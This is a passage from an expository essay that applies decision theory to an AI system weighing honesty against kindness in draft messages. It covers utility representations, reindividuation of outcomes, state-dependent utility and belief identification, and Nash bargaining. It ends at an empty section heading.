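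Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa used a stricter test, based on gambles, in their work on decisions with several criteria. Suppose one coin toss selects between drafts scoring (3, 3) and (1, 1) on honesty and kindness, and another selects between (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both tosses give the same chances of each honesty score and each kindness score, so an agent with additive utility is indifferent between them. With u = f1 + f2 + f1 × f2, the first toss has an expected utility of 9 and the second has 7. If u supplies the logits of a softmax policy, the interaction also appears in the odds. Raising honesty from 1 to 3 adds 4 to a draft's logit when its kindness is 1, and 8 when its kindness is 3.

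### Putting the context into the outcome

Telling a patient the truth at the bedside may be a different outcome from telling it in an online chat, where nobody is there to comfort the patient. If so, an agent that is blunter in one setting than in the other can still have one fixed utility function. The same reasoning applies to the two drafts if the reader counts as part of the outcome. Decision theory has long allowed an outcome's utility to depend on the state of the world in this way.

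The difficulty is knowing where to stop. Take any policy at all, and write π(c) for the option it picks in context c. Now define

U(x, c) = 1 if x = π(c), and 0 otherwise

The policy maximises U in every context. If a policy instead chooses probabilistically and gives every option a nonzero probability, we can set U(x, c) to the logarithm of the probability of x in context c. Applying softmax to these values returns the original probabilities.

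By this standard, a program maximises a utility function even if it takes the shortest draft on weekdays and the longest at weekends, or copies its choices from a table of random digits. The function always fits because it has a separate number for every option in every context. For the same reason, it predicts nothing about unobserved contexts. By contrast, if a function on the drafts alone fits an agent's ranking of ten drafts in the consultation, it also predicts all 45 pairwise preferences between them in the condolence message, and any of those predictions could be wrong.

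### Broome's limit

John Broome illustrated this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with an example that Filipović examines closely in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function on these three outcomes fits them. Cyclic preferences can also leave an agent open to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.

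A shift of weights would produce Maurice's cycle of preferences. His wish not to be a coward has weight only when he has to choose between home and the mountains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a purer case, in which someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. The person gives all the weight to whichever feature stands out in each pair, so the three preferences may not be transitive.

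Splitting "home" in two gives Maurice a consistent ranking, with staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward. But Filipović points out that the same move works for any cycle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". His example is Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return, but who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates certain shares when they appear alongside certain others. Splitting "Fiat" in two removes Herb's cycle just as easily.

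Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can split outcomes as finely as we like, provided the agent is indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier. In the example of the drafts, either rule would probably let us distinguish outcomes by who reads the note, but not just by how the request is worded.

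The drawback is that consistency is no longer enough, and someone also has to judge which differences justify a preference. Broome meant this as an argument against the view, associated with David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself.

The rule is also hard to apply. On Filipović's reading, Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the principle to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović then changes the story so that Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing that after turning down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we have to decide whether Maurice's preference is rational, which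 is what the rule was supposed to help us decide. If silliness counts, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred doesn't.

James Dreier (1996) proposed accepting the agent's own distinctions but requiring more preferences. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", but he can imagine the choice, and his ranking is consistent only if he would prefer home. Filipović objects that Herb could easily have the matching imaginary preferences. Mamou makes the opposite objection with the example of Mauricette. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick on a trip to Italy when she could have stayed home. Her cycle makes as much sense as Maurice's, yet her story gives no reason to think she would pass the test that Maurice passes.

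Mamou's own view is that decision theory starts from a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory is needed to determine which descriptions are right. Filipović answers that what Fiat shares are compared with is relevant to Herb. He would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity, the rule against cycles, only in some domains.

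I see no reason to expect agreement here on what rationality requires, but we can find out whether a fixed utility function describes an agent without it. An investigator can count cowardice, silliness or even hatred of Fiat as part of an outcome, as long as they fix the list of such features before looking at the choices.

### The polite guest

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further than Broome and argued that choices alone can never show whether an agent is consistent. We also need to know something external, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when the host offers a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host adds a large one. Adding a slice that the guest doesn't take has changed the guest's choice between the other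 two.

The guest breaks contraction consistency, a standard rule that an option an agent picks from a large menu must also be its pick from any smaller menu containing it. Politeness can also produce a cycle. In Sen's fruit example, as Mamou retells it, the guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one to leave the big one for the host.

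A menu can affect a diner's choice through information as well as manners. In an example that goes back to Luce and Raiffa in 1957, a diner picks chicken when the only other dish is steak, but picks steak when the menu also has frog's legs. The frog's legs may be a sign that the cook is skilled. The diner's tastes are fixed, and the longer menu changes only what the diner believes about the steak.

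In *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, Baccelli (2013) separates two claims in Sen's paper. The negative claim is that every formal consistency condition has exceptions, and the positive claim is that such a condition has normative force only under some assumptions about preference. The example of the guest supports both claims, because contraction consistency would be a reasonable demand on someone who cared only about cake.

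Critics reply that the example leaves out what the guest cares about. "The medium slice" and "the medium slice, when it is the largest on the plate" are different outcomes, and a guest who ranks them separately is consistent. The critics are right, but they concede much of Sen's point, since only someone who already knows about manners would describe cake this way. Splitting slices by menu can also make contraction consistency impossible to violate, because if every slice counts as a new option whenever the plate changes, no two menus share an option.

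The polite guest's utility function still isn't empty, because it is short. Let the utility of a slice be its size, minus a large penalty if it is the largest on offer. This rule covers every possible plate of cake. Given slices of size 1, 2, 3 and 4, the guest should take the 3, and taking the 2 would refute the function. Herb's function has no such rule and needs a separate entry for each awkward pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a trade-off between fit and simplicity as one possible limit on how finely to describe outcomes, and that trade-off gives a clear answer here.

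Franz Dietrich and Christian List's framework, which the encyclopedia also describes, helps specify what a list of outcomes contains. They distinguish three kinds of properties: those of the option itself, such as a slice's size; those of the option's relation to the context, such as being the largest slice on the plate; and those of the context, such as the time of day. An investigator can allow the first two kinds and exclude the time of day.

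### Fixing the outcomes first

To test whether an agent has a fixed utility function, an investigator can list the features that distinguish one outcome from another, then offer the agent the same pairs of outcomes in contexts that differ only in other features. If the agent's ranking changes between contexts, it has no fixed utility function over outcomes defined by those features.

If the outcomes are listed as drafts alone, the reversal between the consultation and the condolence message rules out a fixed utility function. If each outcome also includes the reader, the two contexts share no outcomes, so the reversal is no evidence either way. The investigator should then keep the widow as the reader and vary the wording of the request. If draft A ranked higher under one wording and draft B under another, that would also rule out a fixed utility function over drafts and readers.

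To detect a change in weights, an investigator has to choose the pairs of drafts as carefully as the contexts. Suppose rewording the physician's request moved the weights from 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on kindness to 0.55 and 0.45. Draft A would still rank above B, so an investigator with only those drafts would see no reversal. The exchange rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.22 points of kindness per point of honesty, and only a pair that trades the two at a rate in between would reveal the change. For example, a draft that is 3 points more honest and 4 points less kind than another would go from leading by 0.2 to trailing by 0.15.

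When a utility function fails to predict an agent's choices, an investigator can always add the feature that caused the failure to the list of features that define an outcome, then try again. A fair test of the new list uses contexts that played no part in drawing it up. For example, if "requested as a case review" becomes part of the outcome, the new function should predict the agent's choices for other patients when the request has that wording. If it doesn't, and the investigator then adds the patient's name, the list is heading towards a separate entry for every choice the agent has made.

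## What does state-dependent utility allow, and what can it not identify?

Economists call a utility function state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world, as the value of a blunt note may depend on who reads it. Kenneth Arrow introduced such functions into the theory of insurance in 1953. An agent with a state-dependent utility function can choose and plan as consistently as any other, but an observer cannot tell from its choices what it believes.

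### Savage's framework

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard framework in 1954. A state is a way the world might be, an outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. In health insurance, the states might be "healthy" and "ill", and the outcomes might be amounts of money. Buying a policy is an act that leaves the buyer slightly poorer if healthy and much richer if ill.

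Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts as if by computing, for each act f,

sum over states s of p(s) × u(f(s))

where p(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s and f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state. The utility of $100 is the same in every state, which lets an observer read beliefs off bets. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if it stays dry, they must think rain is more likely.

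Three of the axioms matter here. The sure-thing principle requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome does not change which act the agent prefers. The third axiom, P3, requires an agent that prefers one outcome to another to keep that preference in every state the agent considers possible. The fourth, P4, requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on.

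State-dependent utility satisfies the sure-thing principle, but it can violate P3, P4, both or neither. Baccelli (2015) shows this in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* with a story Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and an observer offers him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances. If she lives, the utility of $x to him is x. Baccelli considers four ways Mr Smith might react if she dies.

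| If she dies, Mr Smith | Utility of $x | His probability that she dies | What the bets show |
|---|---|---|---|
| becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 fails: he bets on her survival for $100, but on her death for 25 cents |
| renounces wealth | −x | 1/3 | P3 fails: he prefers more money overall, but less if she dies |
| stops caring about anything | the same for all x | 1/2 | All axioms hold, but he seems certain that she will live |
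| enjoys money half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | All axioms hold, but he seems to give her death a probability of 1/3 |

The first row is closest to what insurance economists usually assume, so P4 is the axiom that fails in the standard case. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, found that state-dependent expected utility is Savage's system without P4. Their version keeps P3, so it does not cover the Mr Smith who renounces wealth or the system whose preference between its two drafts reverses with the reader.

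### Choosing and planning

An agent with state-dependent utility still maximises expected utility. The formula only needs a second entry in the utility function:

sum over states s of p(s) × u(f(s), s)

Each state contributes its own term to expected utility. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, they share that term, and it cancels when the agent compares them, so the sure-thing principle still holds.

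Suppose the system has to prepare a file without knowing whether the physician or the widow will open it, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Draft A is worth 2.2 if the physician reads it and 1.8 if the widow does, and draft B the reverse. Either draft alone has an expected utility of 2. If the system can show A to the physician and B to the widow, the expected utility rises to 2.2.

When the system learns who has opened the file, only that reader's term still matters, and the draft it planned to show that reader is still the best one. So state-dependent utility gives an agent no reason to abandon its plans. An agent would have a reason if it judged its plans by its current weights instead of the weights that belong to each state.

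### Only the product shows

Suppose the file has one page that only the physician would read and another that only the widow would read, and the system has time to make only one of them more honest. The value of adding a point of honesty to a page is the probability that its reader opens the file times the weight the system puts on honesty towards that reader.

| Beliefs (physician, widow) | Honesty weights (physician, widow) | Value of a point on the physician's page | Value of a point on the widow's page |
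|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 3) | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| (1/4, 3/4) | (2, 2) | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The system in the first row assigns the two readers equal probability of opening the file and gives honesty towards the widow three times as much weight. The system in the second row gives honesty towards each reader equal weight, but assigns the widow three times the physician's probability of opening the file. Both systems would give up to three points on the physician's page for one on the widow's, so they make the same choices between any two versions of the file.

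The same construction works for any agent that maximises expected utility. Take any other probabilities q that give every state a positive chance, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). The new probabilities cancel:

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x, s) = p(s) × u(x, s)

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, stresses that this works even when the agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms. Savage's theorem gives unique probabilities only if we also assume that utility does not depend on the state, and no choice among acts can test that assumption. If an agent's choices depend on what it gets in some state, an observer can infer that the agent considers the state possible, but not how likely the agent considers it.

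Rescaling doesn't change the exchange rate between honesty and kindness within a state, so an observer can still measure that rate when the agent knows the state.

If both systems always take the best option, their responses to evidence don't distinguish them. Evidence multiplies both sets of beliefs by the same likelihoods, so the products keep the same ratio. Softmax choices can distinguish them. Before the system learns that the physician has opened the file, a point of honesty on that page adds 1/2 to the logit in both systems. Afterwards it adds 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Dividing the earlier figure by the later one gives the system's probability for the physician, which is 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. But this works only if the news doesn't change the common scale of the logits, and normalisation inside a network can change it.

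### Why it matters which is right

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives an insurance example. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money would be worth three times as much to her with her husband well, the same indifference means she thinks he has only a 75% chance.

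An insurer can use either figure to predict which other policies she would buy against his paralysis, but predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires the right one. Mononen makes a similar point about public health campaigns in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*. Information may help if smokers keep smoking because they think only heavy smokers get cancer, but if they know the risk and find it hard to stop, a campaign should make stopping easier.

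### Two currencies

Betting only with prizes whose worth seems constant does not avoid the problem. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the probabilities an observer infers depend on which outcomes the observer treats as constant. In their example, the states are exchange rates between two currencies.

Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar in the first state and one that pays a dollar in the second. If we treat a dollar as the constant prize, the trader gives each state a probability of 1/2. But a dollar in the second state is half a euro, so the trader must value a ticket that pays a euro in the second state twice as much as one that pays a euro in the first. If we treat a euro as the constant prize, the probabilities are therefore 1/3 and 2/3.

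The trader satisfies Savage's axioms in either currency, but each currency gives a different set of "unique" probabilities. The same problem could arise in scoring honesty. Suppose more people read the file in one state than in the other. Two observers might then infer different beliefs from the same choices if one counts false sentences and the other counts misled readers.

### Asking the agent to suppose the odds

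One remedy is to replace the agent's own probabilities with stated ones. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) considers the preferences an agent would have under a hypothetical probability distribution and requires the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with them.

An observer might tell the system to suppose that the two readers are equally likely. If it would then give up three points on the physician's page for one on the widow's, its weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, and its actual choices imply beliefs of (1/2, 1/2). If it would trade one for one, its weights are equal, and the same choices imply beliefs of (1/4, 3/4).

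The method depends on the agent actually reasoning with the stated odds. Its choices under the supposition can't prove that it does, because they again show only products of probability and utility. Baccelli reports a proof by Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin that comparisons under one supposed distribution at a time are not enough to identify beliefs uniquely.

A stronger version needs preferences across different distributions. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, imagine a football fan deciding whether to go to an open stadium or watch at home. The fan can say in advance what they would do if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain. But the theory also requires the fan to compare being at the stadium in the rain with being at home in the sunshine, and to rank lotteries over such pairs of prize and state.

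These rankings reveal u(x, s) without involving the fan's beliefs about rain. The fan's ordinary choices reveal the product p(s) × u(x, s), so comparing the two state by state gives p(s). Karni and Schmeidler prove that these probabilities are unique if, in every state, the agent prefers some prize to another. Their consistency axiom requires the fan to have the same tastes within each state in both kinds of comparison.

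Nobody can offer the fan a choice between rain and sunshine. For Mr Smith, the theory would require a preference between "$100 and my wife has survived" and "$0 and my wife has died", which Baccelli calls an impossible choice. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine actually facing such a choice, but they think people can make such comparisons. They point out that someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes their chances of dying, and so reveals a preference between prospects with different probabilities of death.

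### Letting the agent influence the state

The economist Jacques Drèze built a method on this kind of influence. Influence usually makes bets harder to interpret. If an archer can win $100 by missing the target, they may bet on a miss because they plan to miss, not because they doubt their aim. But an agent's efforts to bring about a state also show how much it wants that state, which can't be learned from the bets of an agent with no influence.

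A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose an agent responds to one act in a way that makes the chances of two states (1/2, 1/2), and to another in a way that makes them (1/4, 3/4). To construct a rival explanation, we multiply the probability of the first state by a and that of the second by b, and divide the utilities by the same factors. If utility depends on the state but not on the act, a and b must be the same for both acts. The new probabilities must also sum to 1 for each act:

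a/2 + b/2 = 1

a/4 + 3b/4 = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no rival. An agent without influence has the same probabilities for every act, which leaves one equation with infinitely many solutions.

Baccelli proves more generally that if there are n states, and the agent's influence produces n sets of probabilities none of which is a weighted sum of the others, no rival explanation exists. The proof assumes that exerting influence takes the agent no effort, or the same effort every time. That assumption would fail for someone who finds it exhausting to prevent one state and easy to prevent another. Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that a narrower range of influence identifies beliefs only in part, and suggest returning to hypothetical preferences for the rest. The method can't help with Mr Smith at all, because nothing he does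 affects whether his wife survives.

### Betting on something else

Tsakas avoids both impossible choices and influence by having the agent bet on a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy. In his example, the paralysed man takes part in a trial of a promising drug. His wife knows that he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo, but not which one he got.

Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received. So bets on the drug that count only if he recovers reveal her beliefs about the drug in that case, and likewise for bets that count only if he doesn't. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that he received the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he stays paralysed. If r is her overall probability of recovery, these figures must average out to the known 50%:

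0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5

This gives r = 0.25, so she gives "recovers on the placebo" a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The placebo has a probability of 0.5, so his chance of recovery if he gets the placebo is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%, the same chance she would have given him without a trial.

The method assumes that she doesn't care about the drug itself once she knows the state of his health, which would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. It also assumes that the placebo leaves her opinion of his chances unchanged and that she accepts the stated 50%. We can't test any of these assumptions from her choices, though if the first holds, and only then, we can test a fourth, that her beliefs about the drug differ between recovery and paralysis.

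Small errors in the assumptions can also change the answer a lot. If the wife privately thinks that the doctors favoured her husband and gives him a 60% chance of having received the drug, the same two bets imply that r is 0.5. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo would then be 25%, but an observer who assumed a 50% chance that he received the drug would report 10%.

Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable, which economists use to estimate a cause's effect when other factors obscure it. Both require an untestable assumption, but the investigator can look for a setting where it is plausible. If people doubt the drug trial, Tsakas suggests a proxy such as a harmless gene that affects recovery and that half of all men carry. The proxy method is the most practical of the remedies because it uses ordinary bets and the investigator can choose the proxy.

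### Can choices ever be enough?

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that if an agent can't influence the events in question, any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices. One of his two arguments is that when all of Savage's axioms hold, as they do for the Mr Smith who enjoys money half as much, the rival explanations predict the same choices, so we can't use choices to decide between them.

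Even when the axioms fail, choices may not reveal an agent's beliefs. Baccelli imagines an agent for whom the utility of $x is x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. Ordinary methods infer beliefs by comparing bets across events, but this agent's tastes have too little in common across the four events for such comparisons to work. Baccelli knows of no theorem for recovering its beliefs from choices alone, and considers one unlikely. Unlike the first argument, which is a proof, this one leaves open that someone may find a method.

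Savage wanted to build the state into the outcome, so that "$50 and the operation succeeded" would be one outcome. But this creates acts that yield "$50 and the operation succeeded" even if the operation fails. He admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Baccelli later found an exception for agents that don't maximise expected utility. An agent might consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by whichever set gives that act the lowest expected utility. The agent then uses different probabilities for different acts, which yields the same kind of equations as Drèze's method even if the agent has no influence over anything.

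In Mononen's extreme case, a customer treats every probability of injury from 0 to 1 as plausible and judges each insurance policy by the probability that makes it look worst. The customer buys just enough cover to be equally well off injured or healthy, so the purchase shows at what amounts of money the two states have equal utility. Mononen therefore calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case". But as Baccelli points out, the probabilities recovered in this way may mix what the agent believes with how much it dislikes uncertainty. This approach also doesn't work for agents that maximise expected utility.

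### Caring less, or believing that less depends on it

The same problem arises for an AI system with context-dependent weights when it is unsure how much its honesty will matter. In the running example, honesty's weight falls from 0.6 in the consultation to 0.4 in the condolence message. A second system might give honesty a weight of 0.6 in both, but believe that the remark about earlier tests matters only if the reader takes it in. It is certain that the physician will and thinks it 2/3 likely that the widow will, so its expected weight on honesty in the condolence message is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. If the two systems treat kindness alike, both send the widow the blunt draft 40% of the time.

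Someone who wanted the widow to receive the truth would need to change the first system's values, but might only need to correct the second system's belief. If the user says that the widow will read every word, the second system's weight on honesty rises to 0.6, equal to its weight on kindness, so it sends the blunt draft 50% of the time. The first system still sends it 40% of the time. This version of the supposed-odds remedy works only if the system believes the user and the user's statement doesn't change the weights in some other way.

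Asking the system how likely the widow is to notice the remark would also provide evidence beyond its choices of draft. But the probability it states may not be the one it acts on, which is one reason economists prefer bets to such questions.

Measuring the belief inside the network, separately from its effect on the choice, could help. Direct logit attribution would not be enough, because it would show the same contribution from honesty in both systems. A researcher could instead train a probe on prompts that state how closely the reader will read, then apply it to prompts that don't. If the probe's output is lower for the widow than for the physician, the researcher could change the network's activations to raise it to the physician's level. In the second system, this should increase honesty's contribution to the logits by half. In the first, the probe's output should already be the same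 for both readers.

The probe's output would need calibrating, because it isn't automatically a probability. The researcher could compare it with the system's predictions on a separate task, such as whether the widow will write back with a question about the tests. A language model also has to predict what people write, so it can use such a belief for more than choosing drafts. This is some reason to expect the network to represent the belief separately from the weight. If it stores only the combined figure of 0.4, no examination of the network will reveal how much of that figure is belief and how much is weight.

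## Is the outcome a weighted sum, a bargain between the values, or neither?

People often describe a difficult decision as a compromise with themselves. If an agent's values compromised the way two negotiators do, the agent would choose differently from one that only adds up weighted scores. Economists have an exact theory of bargaining, so we can work out how the choices would differ.

### The Nash bargaining solution

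Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating but who prefer different agreements. An agreement is worth u1 to one and u2 to the other. If they fail to agree, they get d1 and d2, called the disagreement point. They can also let a coin toss, fair or weighted, decide between two agreements, so the set of available points (u1, u2) is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

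Nash assumed that both people are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. His solution has to meet four conditions:

- No available agreement would be better for both people.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- Measuring one person's utility in different units doesn't change the agreement.
- If they would settle on some agreement, they still settle on it when other possible agreements become unavailable.

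The only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the point that maximises the product of the two gains, (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2).

The proof also shows which weights a bargain implies. Nash sets the disagreement point to zero and chooses units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). If some available point had a sum above 2, a lottery giving (1, 1) almost always and that point occasionally would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest available product. So (1, 1) also has the largest sum, and the bargain implies equal weights in these units. Nash then draws a symmetric square around all the available points, with (1, 1) on its edge. The first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution for the square, and the last makes it the solution for the original set.

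In the original units, the Nash point maximises a weighted sum in which party i's utility has the weight

1 / (u_i − d_i), with u_i measured at the Nash point

The more a party gains from the bargain, the less each further unit of its utility counts. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, so the implied weights are 1/12 and 1/5. Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, because 1 × 1/5 is more than 2 × 1/12, but with equal weights he would have kept it.

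### Why one choice cannot settle the question

On a convex set, every efficient outcome, including the Nash point, maximises some weighted sum of the values. There is always a straight line that touches the set at that outcome and has the whole set on one side, and its slope gives the weights. So an observer who sees one efficient choice can explain it by a weighted sum, however the agent arrived at it.

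Suppose the two parties are honesty and kindness, their utilities are the scores, and the disagreement point is zero. A lottery that picks draft A with probability p has expected scores of (1 + 2p, 3 − 2p). Their product is largest at p = 1/2, where the expected scores are (2, 2) and the implied weights are equal.

If someone makes draft B much kinder without making it less honest, so that it scores (1, 6), the product (1 + 2p) × (6 − 5p) is largest at p = 0.35. Under the bargain, the agent therefore still picks A 35% of the time, and the expected scores are (1.7, 4.25). The implied weights are 1/1.7 and 1/4.25, or about (0.71, 0.29) when rescaled to sum to 1. An agent with fixed, equal weights would switch to B, which now averages 3.5 to A's 2.

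Under the implied weights, A and B tie at 2.43. An agent that maximised this weighted sum would be indifferent between A, B and every lottery over them, while the bargain selects one lottery.

### Choosing a disagreement point

Two people who fail to agree can walk away, but it is unclear what that would mean for two values inside one agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face this problem when they treat moral theories as bargainers within an agent who is unsure which theory is true. They raise each theory's gain to a power equal to the agent's confidence in that theory. For the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, they consider each theory's worst available option, letting a randomly drawn theory decide, and something external such as doing nothing.

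The bargain's result depends on the disagreement point. If that point is each value's worst available score, 1 for both honesty and kindness, the bargain picks A half the time even when B scores (1, 6). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options and this disagreement point, the bargain gives the option each theory ranks higher a probability equal to that theory's exponent, however large the gains.

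The bargaining rule is also open to dispute. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

| Rule, when B scores (1, 6) | Chance of A | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with fixed, equal weights | 0% | (1, 6) |
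| Nash, disagreement at (0, 0) | 35% | (1.7, 4.25) |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky, disagreement at (0, 0) | 44% | (1.89, 3.78) |
| Nash, disagreement at (1, 1) | 50% | (2, 3.5) |

The last three rows have the same implied weights, (0.71, 0.29), because those are the only weights under which the drafts tie. An observer would also need the probabilities to tell these bargains apart.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution doesn't satisfy Nash's last condition. Take the original drafts A and B, add the gentle but clear draft C, which scores (2.4, 2), and keep the disagreement point at zero. Nash's rule picks C with or without A. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule picks C with probability 83% and B with probability 17%. Removing A raises the probability of B to 36%, even though the rule never picked A. Without A, the best available honesty score falls from 3 to 2.4, so the same honesty score is a larger fraction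 of the best available.

Their solution instead satisfies a monotonicity condition that Nash's rule can violate. Suppose someone makes draft A kinder, raising its score from (3, 1) to (3, 1.8). Nash's rule switches from C to A, so the kindness of the chosen note falls from 2 to 1.8. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, expected kindness rises from 2.17 to 2.25.

Nash's last condition is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Luce's condition of the same name, under which the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu. In the consultation, the softmax choice between A and B gives average scores of (2.2, 1.8). Adding a draft that scores (2, 2) leaves the odds between A and B at 3 to 2, as Luce requires, but changes the average scores to (2.13, 1.87). Nash's condition rules out this change because a coin toss between A and B already offered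 (2, 2). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that writers on social choice usually call conditions like Nash's "contraction consistency", the rule that Sen's polite guest broke.

### Gains, units and lotteries

One way to tell a bargain from a fixed sum is to change only the available gains and see whether the exchange rate between the values changes. When draft B's kindness rises from 3 to 6, the exchange rate at the Nash point rises from 1 to 2.5 points of kindness per point of honesty, whereas a fixed sum's rate would stay the same.

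Another test is to double every kindness score, including the one at the disagreement point. Draft A then scores (3, 2) and draft B scores (1, 6). An agent with fixed, equal weights goes from being indifferent to preferring B, but the Nash bargain still gives each draft an even chance.

This insensitivity to units has a drawback, because the bargain also ignores how much more is at stake on one view than on another. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, someone is 60% confident that eating meat is fine, and on that view slightly prefers to eat it. They are 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. A weighted sum can favor not eating meat, because so much more is at stake on the second view. By the result for two options, a Nash bargain with the worst options as its disagreement point would have this person eat meat with probability 0.6, and that probability would be the same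 if eating meat were a hundred times worse on the second view.

A weighted sum can pass both tests if it first divides each value's scores by their range across the menu. When B scores (1, 6), the ranges are 2 and 5, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/5, which are in the same ratio as the weights implied by the Nash bargain. An observer would need to offer a lottery to distinguish an agent that uses this weighted sum from one that uses the Nash bargain.

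*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) raised the problem for societies. In Diamond's example, as explained in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), a government has one indivisible good to give to either of two identical people. It is indifferent between the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), but many people would think it strictly better to toss a coin, which gives both a fair chance. No weighted sum of expected utilities can rank the coin toss above both outcomes. If two options tie at 2, any lottery over them is also worth 2, and if they don't tie, the lottery's value lies between theirs. But the Nash product is 3 for each of the original drafts and 4 for an even lottery over them.

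John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every individual and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the individuals are, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem also applies with values in place of individuals, so an agent that strictly prefers the coin toss must break one of these assumptions. The Nash bargainer breaks the assumption that the agent as a whole ranks lotteries by expected utility.

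As with the guest's slices of cake, counting "the draft that won a fair toss" as a separate outcome could restore expected utility, so an investigator has to rule out this way of counting outcomes before running the test.

A strict preference for the lottery rules out a weighted sum on the chosen outcomes, but doesn't prove a bargain. Epstein and Segal assume such a preference, and assume that a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 between two tied options is as good as one with the chances swapped. With standard conditions on continuity and unanimity, they derive a family of quadratic functions. The Nash product for two parties belongs to this family, but a sum with a penalty for unequal scores can also give the lottery a higher score than the drafts. For instance, u1 + u2 − 0.1 × (u1 − u2)² is 3.6 for each draft and 4 for the coin toss. This function fails the test on units, because doubling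 the kindness scores breaks the tie between the drafts.

A preference for middle options isn't enough either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals, who feels drawn to splitting the money. If every extra pound is worth as much as the last under each moral theory, the Nash rule ranks splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it equally. They doubt that such donors would be just as happy with the coin. An experimenter therefore has to offer the coin toss itself, because a compromise draft that scores (2, 2) would test something else.

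### Decisions taken together

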